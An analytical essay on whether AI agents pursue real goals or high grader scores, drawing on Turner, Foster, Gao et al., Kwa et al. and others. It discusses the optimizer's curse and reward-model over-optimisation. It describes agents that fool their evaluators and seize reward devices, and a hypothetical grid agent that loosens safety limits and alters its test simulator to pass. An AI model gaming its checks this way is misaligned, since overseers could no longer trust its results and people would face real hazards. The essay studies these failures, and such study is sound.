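His example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs through a level toward a coin. Suppose that during training the coin is always at the right-hand end. One agent may have learned to go to the coin, and another to go as far right as it can. They play identically on these levels, so watching more of them wouldn't tell the agents apart. If someone moves the coin, the first agent goes to its new location, while the second runs past it to the wall.

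The word "ultimately" matters here. In Turner's code, the number that diamondShard returns determines every comparison. If a memory fault turned an 80 into an 8,000, the agent would change its plan, so in one sense its decisions are sensitive to the score. The same is true of the grade version, and of any system that calculates before it acts. If this sensitivity were enough, every such system would be a grader-optimizer.

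A better test is to give the agent true information without changing its machinery. If both versions of the program are told that a plan will produce a very high grade and no diamonds, and they believe it, the diamond version drops the plan and the grade version adopts it. The diamond version compares plans by forecasting diamonds and the grade version by forecasting grades, and Foster's question is about which of these the agent forecasts.

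Even this doesn't cover the case where thinking about the plan corrupts the agent's forecast. If the diamond version wrongly expects a full tray as a result, it will carry out the plan. Foster dealt with this case by splitting a grader into two parts, one that predicts the outcome of a plan and one that gives each outcome a score, U(outcome). The score of a plan, EU(plan), is the average of U over the plan's possible outcomes, weighted by the probability the predictor assigns to each.

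An agent can aim for a high U(outcome) or a high EU(plan). In the first case, it wants the real outcome of its plan to score well, and the predictor is only a means to that end. In the second, a predictor that overestimates a plan's results serves the agent's aim as well as a press that makes more diamonds.

The two agents treat the predictor differently, as an invented example shows. Let U be the number of diamonds. The predictor forecasts 140 diamonds from a high-pressure setting and 120 from the usual one. The agent knows from experience that forecasts for the usual setting are always right, but that high-pressure forecasts are right only half the time and 60 diamonds too high the other half. It can also test the press first, which reduces the yield by 2 diamonds, to find out whether today's high-pressure forecast is right.

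- High pressure without a test yields 140 or 80, which is 110 on average.
- The usual setting yields 120.
- If the agent tests first, half the time it learns that high pressure really yields 140, and otherwise it falls back on the usual setting and gets 120. That averages 130, or 128 after the cost of the test.

The agent that wants diamonds therefore runs the test. The agent that wants a high EU(plan), as the predictor computes it, already has a plan that scores 140 and gains nothing by checking whether that score is accurate. It would study the predictor only to find other errors that raise a plan's score.

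Foster concluded that an agent of the first kind no longer counts as a grader-optimizer if it takes the scoring of outcomes as correct by definition and wants a high score for what really happens. This concession makes the category much smaller. A company might write a scoring rule for the tray and train an agent that cares about how the actual tray scores. If the rule also counts zirconia, the agent may fill the workshop with zirconia. That is a failure, but the agent hasn't fooled any forecast, and on Foster's account it is a values-executor that has the wrong values.

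The account also assumes that the agent can doubt its own predictor, as the one with the test does. An agent without this ability just runs the plan with the best forecast, so it is hard to say which of the two scores it "wants". Foster accepted that it may make no sense for such an agent to think that its grader is mistaken. For the simplest planners, then, there may be no definite answer about which description fits.

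### Agents as systems that adapt

Foster said that his criterion comes down to the sort of definition given in *Discovering Agents*, a 2022 paper by Zachary Kenton and colleagues. The paper defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. One of its examples is a mouse that can go left or right to look for cheese. If someone moves the cheese to the other side, or makes the floor so icy that the mouse slides the wrong way, the mouse changes what it does, whereas a ball rolling toward the cheese wouldn't adapt.

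The paper turns this into a procedure that uses causal graphs, which are diagrams of what influences what. Besides the ordinary variables, such as the mouse's choice and its position, the graph includes the rule that sets each variable's value. An experimenter changes one of these rules and checks whether the rule for the mouse's choice changes in response. The pattern of responses shows which variables are decisions and which are the goals of those decisions.

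We can apply the procedure to the two diamond makers by changing how the press settings affect the yield while leaving the checker's numbers as they were, and then doing the reverse. The diamond-seeker adapts to the change in yield, and the grader-optimizer adapts to the change in the numbers. Another of the paper's examples, already close to Turner's case, is a reinforcement learning system with an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues model these as two agents. The actor's utility is the number the critic assigns to its action, and the critic does well when its numbers match the real reward. Turner would recognise the actor, as modelled, as a grader-optimizer.

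The result depends on when the experimenter makes the change. If someone changes the reward rule and then retrains the policy from scratch, the new policy will probably differ from the old one, because training uses reward. This shows that the training process responds to reward, but not that the finished network does. The Pac-Man network described earlier had no way to detect a change in the reward rule. To learn what motivates a trained agent, the experimenter has to change the rule without retraining, let the agent find out about the change, and see what it does.

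### Reward signals and present utility functions

Turner wasn't the first to distinguish agents by how they use an evaluation. In a 2011 paper, Dewey proposed an agent that judges possible futures by its present utility function, and contrasted it with reinforcement learning agents, which plan to receive as much reward as possible.

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Tom Everitt and colleagues mathematically analysed agents that can rewrite their own utility functions. An agent that judges each future by the utility function it would have by then will want to rewrite its function into one that is easy to satisfy. An agent that ignores the possibility of rewriting may rewrite its function by accident. A third type judges each future by its present function and accounts for how a rewritten self would act differently. Everitt and colleagues proved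 that this type has no incentive to make a harmful change. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, discussed these results in 2017 in a passage that Turner later quoted. He described the remedy as a better way of building the reward box into the agent, which then plans to maximise the box's present evaluation of each future instead of the reward it will later receive.

Turner denies that these papers had already drawn his distinction, with reward maximisers on one side and agents like value-child on the other. His reason is that evaluation-child also judges futures directly, using his present model of his mother, and wants a high rating from that model. The proofs don't settle the question either, because they are about a different error.

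The remedy protects the agent's scoring rule from change. The agent must judge any replacement by its present rule, so it gains nothing by switching to an easier one. But the forecasts that go into the rule can still be wrong. The mathematical agents in this literature compute their expectations from a probability model that the theory takes as given, so EU(plan) is the right estimate by assumption, and no one asks whether the agent would welcome an error. A real agent's predictor is an imperfect network, so the agent could refuse every offer to rewrite its utility function and still search for plans that its predictor overrates.

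The older contrast is still useful because it rules out one bad motive. An agent that wants future reward may seize the device that issues it, while an agent that judges futures by its present standards won't seize the device for that reason. But the second agent may want either diamonds or a high forecast of diamonds, and "it uses its present utility function" is true in both cases.

### How an agent finds its options

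Much of the disagreement about Turner's essays is about how an agent comes up with the plans it compares, rather than what its decisions depend on. One agent may score every plan it can represent, while another may start with a plan that usually works and improve it a little, or just react as it has learned to.

Turner counts exhaustive search as grader-optimization whatever the agent wants. This is understandable, since the search returns the highest-scoring plan whether or not the score is deserved. But this classification combines a fact about motives with a fact about search, and several older definitions of optimization help to separate the two.

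*Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or the like for ones that do well by an objective represented inside the system. Turner's planner qualifies because it searches through changes to its plan, with diamondShard as the objective. The grade version qualifies too, but a person who only salivates on hearing the word "candy" doesn't. So we can use the definition to tell whether a system searches, but not whether it is after diamonds or grades.

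Alex Flint's essay *The Ground of Optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system without requiring it to search. Such a system tends to move toward a small set of target states from a much wider range of starting points, and keeps doing so when disturbed. A ball in a bowl counts, because it settles at the bottom wherever it starts and returns there after a push. A team building a house counts too, if the workers and the house are taken together as one system. The definition can be used to identify a system's target. If someone knocks over the diamond-seeker's tray, the workshop as a whole moves back toward a state with diamonds in it. If someone resets the checker, the grader-optimizer's workshop moves back toward a state with a high number. But the definition doesn't distinguish a system that got there by comparing a million plans from one that got there by following a habit.

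Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) describes the difference in method. A selection process can evaluate many candidates and keep the best, as a plant breeder does by growing a thousand seedlings and keeping the tallest. A controller gets one run at the problem and has to respond as it goes along. A thermostat, for example, can't go back and rerun the afternoon. The two often occur together. An agent with a world model acts as a controller in the outside world, because it gets only one run there, but it can select among imagined plans before it acts. It compares forecasts of those plans' results, whereas the breeder measures actual plants, so EU(plan) can differ from U(outcome).

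In *Mesa-Search vs Mesa-Control* (2020), Demski applied the contrast to what training might produce. A trained network might contain a search of its own, or it might steer toward some result without one, through learned responses that happen to fit together. Such a network could still be capable and have aims its designers don't share, so the absence of search doesn't guarantee good behaviour or show what the network steers toward.

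Turner's code falls between exhaustive search and pure reaction, because it chooses among five suggestions at a time, each a small change to its current plan. To argue that this matters, he compared it to gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network in small steps to reduce its loss. Gradient descent doesn't reliably find the lowest loss the network could reach, even though one could say it exists only to make the loss low. Turner gave an example from his collaborator Quintin Pope, in which researchers trained one language model with 1.4 billion adjustable numbers directly and another of the same size to imitate a larger model. Pope and Turner hold that imitation produced a lower loss, which would be impossible if direct training had found the minimum. Turner concludes that if a process takes local steps toward a low number, one can't predict its behaviour by treating it as a process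 that finds the lowest number.

Shah accepted most of the details but didn't see which conclusion they changed. He thought gradient descent could be treated, to a decent first approximation, as minimising the loss. He had also argued that considering only two or three plans does not by itself make an agent safe, because the plans are presumably not random and a clever generative model could already have done the searching. Turner is right that local improvement differs from exhaustive search, but an agent that only improves its plans locally can still aim at the wrong thing.

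### Four combinations

The two questions can be answered separately, which gives four kinds of agent.

| | Wide search | Learned reactions and local improvement |
|---|---|---|
| **Choices depend on the world** | A planner forecasts the yield of all 10,000 combinations of temperature and pressure and runs the best one to get diamonds | Value-child notices that his friends will distract him and finds an excuse to leave |
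| **Choices depend on a score** | Evaluation-child, now superintelligent, looks for whatever his model of his mother rates highest | A student rewords an essay one sentence at a time to get a better mark from a marking program |

The student is a grader-optimizer with limited methods. He tries a longer word and keeps it if the mark goes up, even if the essay gets worse. He may never find a sentence that makes the program award full marks for nonsense, because he doesn't look far enough, but he would use one if a friend showed it to him. His classmate, who uses the same program to write a better essay, may make the same small changes for years but would reject that sentence.

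Value-child is the case that Turner recommends, and his planner in code belongs in the same category. But an agent that works through reactions and small improvements doesn't necessarily belong there. Suppose a third student habitually ends his essays with a quotation because doing so once earned him marks. He keeps doing it even after he is told that the program now ignores quotations and that readers dislike them. His habit doesn't depend on the quality of the essay or on the mark, so by Foster's criterion he is neither a values-executor nor a grader-optimizer, at least as far as quotations go.

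Foster's criterion is awkward for Turner's vocabulary. Turner counts any learned influence on decisions as part of a value, including the rule that makes the candy lover salivate, while Foster counts only what responds to the effects of a choice. Both count the rule that directs the planning machinery to get candy, but only Turner counts the salivation rule. A network trained by reinforcement may contain many rules like the salivation one, so asking whether it wants diamonds or grades may be the wrong question about much of what it does.

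The planner that tries every setting of the press is the hardest to classify. With 10,000 settings and a decent predictor, it is harmless and plainly aims at diamonds. If the forecast for one setting is too high, the workshop loses a few diamonds that day. But if the planner searches every plan it could possibly describe, including plans with text that corrupts its own forecast, it will pick the plan with the highest forecast, as evaluation-child would. It still wants diamonds rather than a high forecast, but that motive no longer affects what it does.

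Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment problems, describes an idealised agent of roughly this sort, a diamond maximiser with unlimited computing power that doesn't have to reason about itself. These assumptions were meant to make the problem easier, but Turner argues that they may make it unsolvable, because an agent that can't think about its own thinking can't decide that a search is a bad idea. Whether an agent with that ability would avoid such searches is a separate question. The example shows why Turner counts exhaustive search as grader-optimization "de facto", though it is probably clearer to say that the search makes the agent's motive irrelevant.

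### The distinction that is left

The difference between the two motives is smaller than Turner's essays suggest, but it is real. It shows when an agent learns that a plan is worse than its score indicates. This is a reason to drop the plan for an agent that wants diamonds, but not for one that wants a high score. The test only applies to agents that can represent the score and the diamonds separately, which many simple systems can't. Computing scores doesn't distinguish the two motives, since both kinds of agent can do it, and neither does the complexity of the scoring or the number of plans an agent considers.

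The difference can also be a matter of degree. Turner's definition refers to an agent's main or only aim, but a trained system might care a lot about diamonds and a little about its grade. Suppose an agent values a plan at 0.9 times the number of diamonds plus 0.1 times the checker's grade. An honest plan with 100 diamonds and a grade of 100 is then worth 100 to it, while a plan with no diamonds and a grade of a million is worth 100,000. Unless something limits how much the grade can contribute, this agent behaves like a grader-optimizer once it finds such a plan. Turner thinks values are usually active only in some situations, and an agent whose interest in its grade works that way needn't behave like this.

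Shah said that before he accepted Turner's practical advice, he would need a definition that met three conditions. It should exclude the planner in the pseudocode. It should include the systems that several proposed training schemes would plausibly produce, such as debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a human judge their answers. And it should imply that those systems are likely to lead to disaster for a reason that doesn't apply equally to values-executors.

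Foster's criterion meets the demand about the pseudocode but doesn't clearly meet the one about training schemes, because a scheme that uses a judge during training may produce an agent that doesn't care about the judge. Turner agreed with Shah that debate and similar methods would produce agents with direct goals, and said he didn't expect anyone to end up with grader-optimizers. If so, his distinction is mainly a warning about how people describe the agent they are trying to build, and it applies to fewer of the agents they are likely to get. A definition alone can't meet the demand about disaster, because the risk depends on how likely a search for high scores is to find plans that don't deserve them.

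## Why maximising an evaluation finds its errors

Turner and Baker argue that a search for high scores is almost bound to find plans that don't deserve them. Their argument has three premises:

1. Any grader that people can build overrates some plans.
2. An agent that searches widely enough will come across some of those plans.
3. An agent that only wants a high score has no reason to pass them over.

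The conclusion that the agent will choose a plan that fools the grader needs one more step, because the agent will pick an overrated plan only if it scores higher than the best honest plan. A grader could be wrong about a billion plans and still rank a good one at the top, if its errors are small. So the argument depends on how large the errors get, as well as on whether they exist.

Graders almost certainly make errors. Turner and Baker imagine a grader consisting of enhanced humans who spend 5,000 years thinking about how many diamonds a plan would produce. People can be manipulated, so some possible plan would presumably impair these judges and get them to write down a huge number. A simpler grader might count the diamonds it predicts will exist in 100 years, and a plan could score well by making diamonds that last only for that moment. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a general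 theorem about replacing the reward designers mean with one that ranks behaviour differently. Some change in behaviour will then raise the substitute and lower the original, except in trivial cases such as a reward that never varies. The theorem doesn't establish how much harm the change does, or whether an agent would find it.

The number of plans grows quickly with their length. With ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, an agent has 10^20 possible plans. A commenter doubted that an open-ended world makes it easier to fool a grader inside the agent's head. Turner replied that more can happen in such a world. He thought it would be far easier to find a real-world scene that compels a human judge to write down a ridiculous number, perhaps by playing on the judge's insecurities, than to find a position in the video game Dota 2 that does so. He worries much less about searches over only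 a few options. If he is grumpy while considering one of three research projects, he may pass over the best one, but he doesn't expect the mistake to be fatal.

Evaluation-child studies his mother's weaknesses to get better ratings, which illustrates the premise about motive. But an agent can also end up with an overrated plan without looking for one, just by comparing plans and choosing the one with the highest score.

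### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a grader is right on average and overrates plans as often as it underrates them. The plan with the highest score is still likely to be one it overrated, because an overestimate helps a plan come top. This bias grows with the number of plans. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

Let V be a plan's true value and X the grader's error, so that the score is U = V + X. Suppose V and X are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a plan scores u, its value and the error have contributed to the score in the same way, so on average each accounts for half of it:

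E[V | U = u] = u/2.

Variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2. Write a(n) for the average size of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The best-scoring of n plans then has an expected score of √2 × a(n), and an expected true value of half that, or a(n)/√2. Since a(5) is about 1.16 and a(1,000,000) is about 4.86, we get:

| Plans compared | Expected score of the winner | Expected true value | Expected error |
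|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

Suppose the workshop's plans yield 100 diamonds on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and the checker's errors have a standard deviation of 10 too. If the agent compares five plans, it picks one with a forecast of about 116 and gets 108. If it compares a million, it picks one with a forecast of about 169 and gets 134. The shortfall grows from about 8 diamonds to about 34, but the yield also grows, so the wider search is worth doing. With a perfect checker, the agent would have picked a plan from the same million that yields 149.

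A noisier checker makes the search less useful but doesn't reverse this. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that for normal distributions the real share of a score's excess over the average is Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)). If the errors have three times the spread of the values, only a tenth of the excess is real. The best of a million plans then has a forecast of about 254 and yields 115, which still beats an average plan. Gao and colleagues point out that noise of this sort can't make the true value fall as the score rises.

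Smith and Winkler also described a remedy, lowering each forecast according to how unreliable it is. Suppose one plan has a forecast of 130 with a typical error of 10, and another has a forecast of 140 with a typical error of 30. The corrected forecasts are 115 and 104, so the agent should choose the plan with the lower original forecast. If every plan has the same typical error, the correction doesn't change their order and only makes the agent less disappointed. Turner and Baker object that the agent's estimates of its own reliability can also be wrong, in which case a very wide search will favour plans whose forecasts look reliable but aren't.

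### Errors large enough to cancel the benefit

True value keeps rising in these examples because very large errors are extremely rare under a bell curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out what happens when large errors are more common. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.) Such errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an error exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Personal wealth is similar, since one billionaire in a room may own more than everyone else there combined.

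Suppose the workshop's plans are as before, but the chance that the checker overrates a plan by more than x diamonds is (10/x)², for x above 10. One plan in 10,000 has an error above 1,000. Among a million plans, the largest error is typically around 12,000, and the next largest is usually thousands lower. Real yields differ by about 100 diamonds at most, so the agent almost always picks the plan with the largest error. On average that plan yields 100 diamonds, the same as a plan picked at random. Picking the top-rated of only five plans would yield somewhat more on average.

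Kwa and colleagues prove a general version for an agent that takes any plan with a score above some threshold. If value and error are independent, and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the value's, then raising the threshold eventually brings the expected value of the chosen plan back to that of an average plan. If the error's tail is light enough and there is no limit to how good a plan can be, the expected value instead rises without limit.

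Even when a grader's errors are light-tailed, maximising its score can select a mediocre plan if the errors are related to the plans' value. Kwa and colleagues describe a grader that is exactly right about very good and very bad plans but noisy about middling ones. Its errors average zero, yet in a large enough search the top score goes to a middling plan that the grader happened to overrate.

They also examined two reward models, which are networks that learn from human comparisons to score a language model's answers. One had 1.4 billion adjustable numbers and the other, Starling, had 7 billion. On 30,000 strings of random text, the smaller model's scores roughly followed a bell curve, but it was unclear whether Starling's did. Starling's scores on 16,000 texts written by a chatbot did follow a bell curve. An automated search for text that Starling would score highly found nothing above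 about 2.2, compared with about 0.3 for the chatbot's usual output.

These results suggest light tails, though the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible texts, and scores can have a light tail even when errors don't. We also learn little from sampling about plans that an agent constructs on purpose. A text that makes the checker print a million might never turn up among a million random plans, but an agent that has read the checker's code could write it down. For such an agent, the size of the largest error it can construct matters more than how rare that error is.

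Even with heavy tails, the workshop only loses the benefit of its search. For a catastrophe, the overrated plan must also do harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that it often would if the agent were capable enough. A humanoid robot with random, untrained controls falls over and lies there, but a superintelligent robot that maximises a random objective rearranges the world to suit it, and the result may look nothing like the world people live in. The average outcome across everything a powerful agent might aim for is therefore much worse than the average across ordinary behaviour.

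Their more realistic case is an agent that runs a power grid's software, with an objective based on the number of outages and on passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading is too high. The agent reduces outages by loosening the safety limits and passes the tests by altering the simulator, which leaves the grid at serious risk of a blackout. The designers could rule out this plan once they knew of it, but they can't list every such plan in advance.

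Marklund and colleagues prove that a safe objective must contain at least D/p bits of information about what its designers want. D grows with the information needed to identify one safe outcome, and p is the highest chance that a capable agent can achieve any particular outcome. Since the agent can't achieve most specific outcomes, the objective must in effect include a long list of safe alternatives. If D were 20 bits and p were one in a million, the designers would have to supply at least 20 million bits. Marklund and colleagues suggest the requirement could reach millions or billions of terabytes for a real coding agent.

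The proof assumes that knowing whether one outcome is good tells the agent nothing about any other outcome. This is a strong assumption, because graders learn from examples by treating similar outcomes alike. An extension lets the agent generalise perfectly within a group of similar outcomes, but still not between groups. The theorem concerns an agent that maximises a flawed score of real outcomes. On Foster's account, such an agent is a values-executor with the wrong values, so the theorem supports the worry about powerful maximisers in general more than the worry about grader-optimizers.

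### Over-optimisation of reward models

Over-optimisation occurs when selecting harder for a reward model's score makes the answers worse. Researchers had often seen this happen, but Gao and colleagues were the first to measure it carefully. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of its 100,000 comparisons between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model's answers for a small model's score and used the large model's score as the measure of real quality. They optimised with both reinforcement learning and a simpler method, best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and a program picks the one with the highest score.

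Quality rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence, a measure of how much the selected answers differ statistically from the language model's usual ones. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 for a thousand answers and 10 for 60,000. Let d be its square root. The gain in quality, R, then follows

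R = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants for a given reward model. Quality peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after looking at values of n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning they found R = d(α − β log d).

Independent noise like that in the worked example can't cause a decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers that are unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may keep giving them higher scores when the extra length no longer helps.

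Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced over-optimisation. A larger language model didn't make it noticeably worse, but Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* also cites experiments in which more capable agents often achieved a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones. Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for real quality and reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons.

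Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much extra comparison data helps. They used a model with 70 billion parameters as a stand-in for human judges and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters, varying the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. They tested each reward model on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers to each, and found the value of n that gave the best real quality.

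This peak gain was roughly a constant plus a multiple of √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. The formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation when the comparisons were free of errors, and about 95 to 96% when noise had reversed a third of them. In the underlying theory, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. The exact shape of the curve is uncertain because log M fitted almost as well in several tests, but the benefit of extra data clearly diminishes.

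The theory also implies a limit to useful search. With a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in quality can't exceed

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of quality among answers and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K is larger than about log M, selecting harder can't raise this ceiling, and it risks over-optimisation. Aouad and colleagues compare the whole process to choosing among draws from a bell curve on the basis of noisy comparisons, which is close to the worked example. For a large number of draws, n, the best one is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above average. (This approximation is rough. It gives 5.3 for a million draws, and the exact figure is 4.9.)

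In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes its answers as usual and a program sorts them by score, so no part of the process is trying to get a high score. These measurements therefore support the premises about graders and search, but they don't test the premise about motive. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

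### Proposed repairs

Turner and Baker doubt that designers can solve this problem by improving the grader along with the agent. Checking a plan usually takes less skill than inventing one, so the grader might be able to stay ahead. But they argue that checking stops being easier when the agent knows how the grader works and designs its plan to get past it. They suspect that even a human-level judge couldn't withstand a human-level agent that cared only about the rating.

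Wei Dai described a more cautious judge. Given 5,000 years to evaluate a plan, he would spend the first 4,999 improving himself and his AI assistants without looking at it. If he still wasn't sure he could evaluate it safely, he would return an error instead of a score. Turner answered that the agent would still find a way to exploit the procedure unless all of it was perfectly robust. That seems too strong, since a judge who refuses to score most strange plans leaves the agent far fewer to exploit. But the judge must recognise which plans to refuse, including some that the agent has designed to look ordinary.

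In practice, better graders help up to a point. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining a reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which combining several reward models also reduced the damage.

Turner's deeper objection is that a better grader doesn't remove the conflict within the system. He cites Arbital's non-adversarial principle, under which designers shouldn't build a computation that searches for ways to harm them, even if they expect to contain it, because at best it wastes computing power. In a grader-optimizer with a well-defended grader, one part searches for ways to fool the other, and the other is built to resist. This is like designing a toaster with one element to heat the bread and a refrigerator to cool it.

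Dai pointed out that charitable funders already face this problem, since they judge proposals from people who want their money. They respond by making their evaluations harder to fool, without concluding that the effort is hopeless. Turner agreed that funders should do this, but said that they have to deal with whatever applicants exist, while someone designing a system from scratch doesn't have to include applicants who have a reason to fool the evaluation.

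Another repair is to have the agent satisfice, which means accepting any plan that is good enough. In the workshop with bell-curve errors, a random plan among those with a forecast above 120 yields about 113 diamonds. With heavy-tailed errors and a very high threshold, it yields 100, by the theorem of Kwa and colleagues. Turner and Baker worry that the plans above a high threshold might still mostly involve building a dangerous superintelligence. They later added that if the grader's scores are capped at 1, some good plans will probably get the maximum, but many bad ones probably will too. A low threshold is safer, but then the agent accepts plans that aren't much better than average.

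Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher, proposed a more careful version in 2016, called quantilization. The agent starts from a stock of ordinary plans, such as those a person might come up with, ranks them by score, and picks one at random from the top 1%. This makes no plan more than 100 times as likely as before, so if one ordinary plan in a million is disastrous, the risk is at most one in 10,000, however wrong the grader's scores are. Turner and Baker ask where the stock of plans would come from and where to put the cutoff, and they doubt that any cutoff would work if all sequences of actions were equally likely. They are probably right about that case, but a designer could start from human plans instead. The drawback is that the agent can't do much better than a person who made a hundred attempts and kept one of the best.

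In a related method, developers of language models often penalise the model during training for moving away from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked no better than stopping the training early, though they thought this might depend on their settings. Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty can fail completely if the scores have a heavy tail. For example, a model could behave normally except in one answer in 10,000, which gets an undeserved score of a million. This would raise the model's average score by 100 but hardly change its overall behaviour, so the penalty would stay small.

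Marklund and colleagues prove that optimizing some objectives that contain very little information about what people want is still better than not optimizing at all, if there is a strong enough limit on how hard the agent optimizes. Such limits also reduce what the agent can achieve, which is a problem if its competitors don't use them.

### Competition with agents that argmax

Dai argued that an AI that doesn't at least approximate argmax would lose to one that does in a fair contest, such as economic competition from equal starting resources. If so, safe AIs would be at a competitive disadvantage, which developers might refuse to accept. He is right in the workshop with bell-curve errors, where a firm that compares a million plans gets 134 diamonds and a rival that compares five gets 108.

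Turner thinks this is backwards. An agent that considers every plan has to consider plans that would trick or damage it, so it must spend effort protecting its evaluation from its own search. He says that if he argmaxed over his own judgements, he would have to think through the most terrifying ideas possible and rate none of them unusually highly. He thinks an agent with limited computing power does better to ignore most possible plans and choose carefully which ones to think about. An agent that wants diamonds also loses diamonds whenever it fools itself, so argmax works against the agent's goal. Turner is right in the heavy-tailed workshop, where the firm that compares a million plans gets only 100 diamonds and its rival gets more.

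Turner's claim about wasted effort is less convincing. One critic described a planner whose world model consists of small, simply connected parts. It can consider an enormous number of plans without examining each one, much as navigation software finds the shortest route without listing every route. Such a planner wastes very little effort, and removing the deceptive plans from its search would make it more complicated. The critic also saw no reason why the plans that a limited agent happens to miss should be the deceptive ones. But Turner doesn't rely on the agent missing them by luck. He expects an agent that can reason about its own thinking to predict that some lines of thought would mislead it, and to avoid them because following them would leave it with fewer diamonds.

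## Whether steering agents avoid the problem

Turner proposes building an agent that doesn't need a secure grader. In support, he argues that a values-executor's values can be somewhat wrong without ruining the result, and that a values-executor that can think about its own thinking will try to avoid plans that would fool it. These claims are independent, since an agent could be very good at not fooling itself and still want the wrong thing.

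### How wrong a value can be

Turner compares two students who care about school. One cares slightly more about grades and spends some of her revision time on test-taking tricks. The other cares slightly more about learning and sometimes forgets a quiz while absorbed in a physics book. Their values differ, but both will probably learn a lot and get good marks. Turner also imagines two people fanatical about diamonds, one preferring pink and the other white. He would expect both to make diamonds if they became superintelligent. He wouldn't expect this of an AI that wants high evaluations of its diamond-making, even though its goal might also look only slightly wrong.

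A value can also be badly wrong in situations that rarely come up. Turner imagines having a value that controls all his decisions when he sees one particular QR code and otherwise does nothing. His life would probably be much the same. He also describes a man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive toward his wife. If the man knows this about himself while he is away from the house, he will avoid it and try to get rid of the anger. A similar flaw in a grader is more dangerous, because a grader-optimizer would seek out the situation that triggers it.

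In these examples the agent values nearly the right thing, or values the right thing nearly everywhere. Even then, a small change in values might cause a large change in behaviour. One reader pointed out that if we keep strengthening an agent's liking for candy, at some point killing everyone and taking their candy may become its favourite plan. Turner agreed that such thresholds probably exist and called them "a key source of danger". He wants to find out which changes cross a threshold and which don't. The same reader also worried about vague values, since an AI that values humans might keep them alive but comatose, even if nobody had fooled it.

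Another critic thinks that intelligent agents don't leave their values in the loose form Turner describes. Suppose a pandemic closes value-child's school, and he goes to live on a tropical island with a grandmother who bakes cakes and never disciplines him. His habits for getting away from conversations about Fortnite are useless there. To keep working, he has to recognise that his impulses were all making him work hard, and adopt hard work as an explicit goal. The critic expects a sufficiently reflective agent to do this with all its values, with results that may surprise whoever trained it. A kind person with separate impulses to cheer people up, be a good friend and not kill anyone may combine them into a single ethical theory and do extreme things in its name. If minds develop this way, imperfections in an agent's values are tolerable only until the agent turns those values into a theory.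 However, the critic's evidence is mostly about unusually philosophical people, and many of them keep the impulses they should ignore according to their theory.

A later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of superintelligent AI. The essay argues that an AI could be safe even if its motives are nothing like a person's. Image classifiers can be reliable enough to use even though they make some mistakes that no human would make. Similarly, if current AI systems behave safely in new situations because of a mix of strange drives, more powerful systems might too. This supports Turner's view that a motive needn't be exact, but the argument depends on the safety record of current systems. The comparison with classifiers is also limited, because a powerful agent has a lot of control over the situations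 it ends up in, while a classifier doesn't choose the images it sees.

### Avoiding thoughts that would fool the agent

Turner treats deciding what to think about as a decision like any other. A writer can ask whether five more minutes on a paragraph will improve it, and a diamond-seeking AI can ask which line of thought is likely to lead to diamonds. The AI's values influence what it thinks about in the same way they influence what it does.

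Suppose the AI can either work on its press or imagine, in detail, a hostile superintelligence that argues for its own construction. If the AI followed the argument to the end, it might be persuaded and give the plan the highest rating it can represent. But first it has to rate the option of imagining the superintelligence. It predicts that it would end up deceived and with few diamonds, so in Turner's illustration it rates this option −1. The AI works on the press instead and never computes the plan's enormous rating.

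A commenter on *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* applied the same reasoning to search, arguing that an agent that understands the optimizer's curse will refuse, in its own interest, to search all plans for the top-rated one. The commenter suggested that showing a future language model an article about the curse might be enough to make it refuse.

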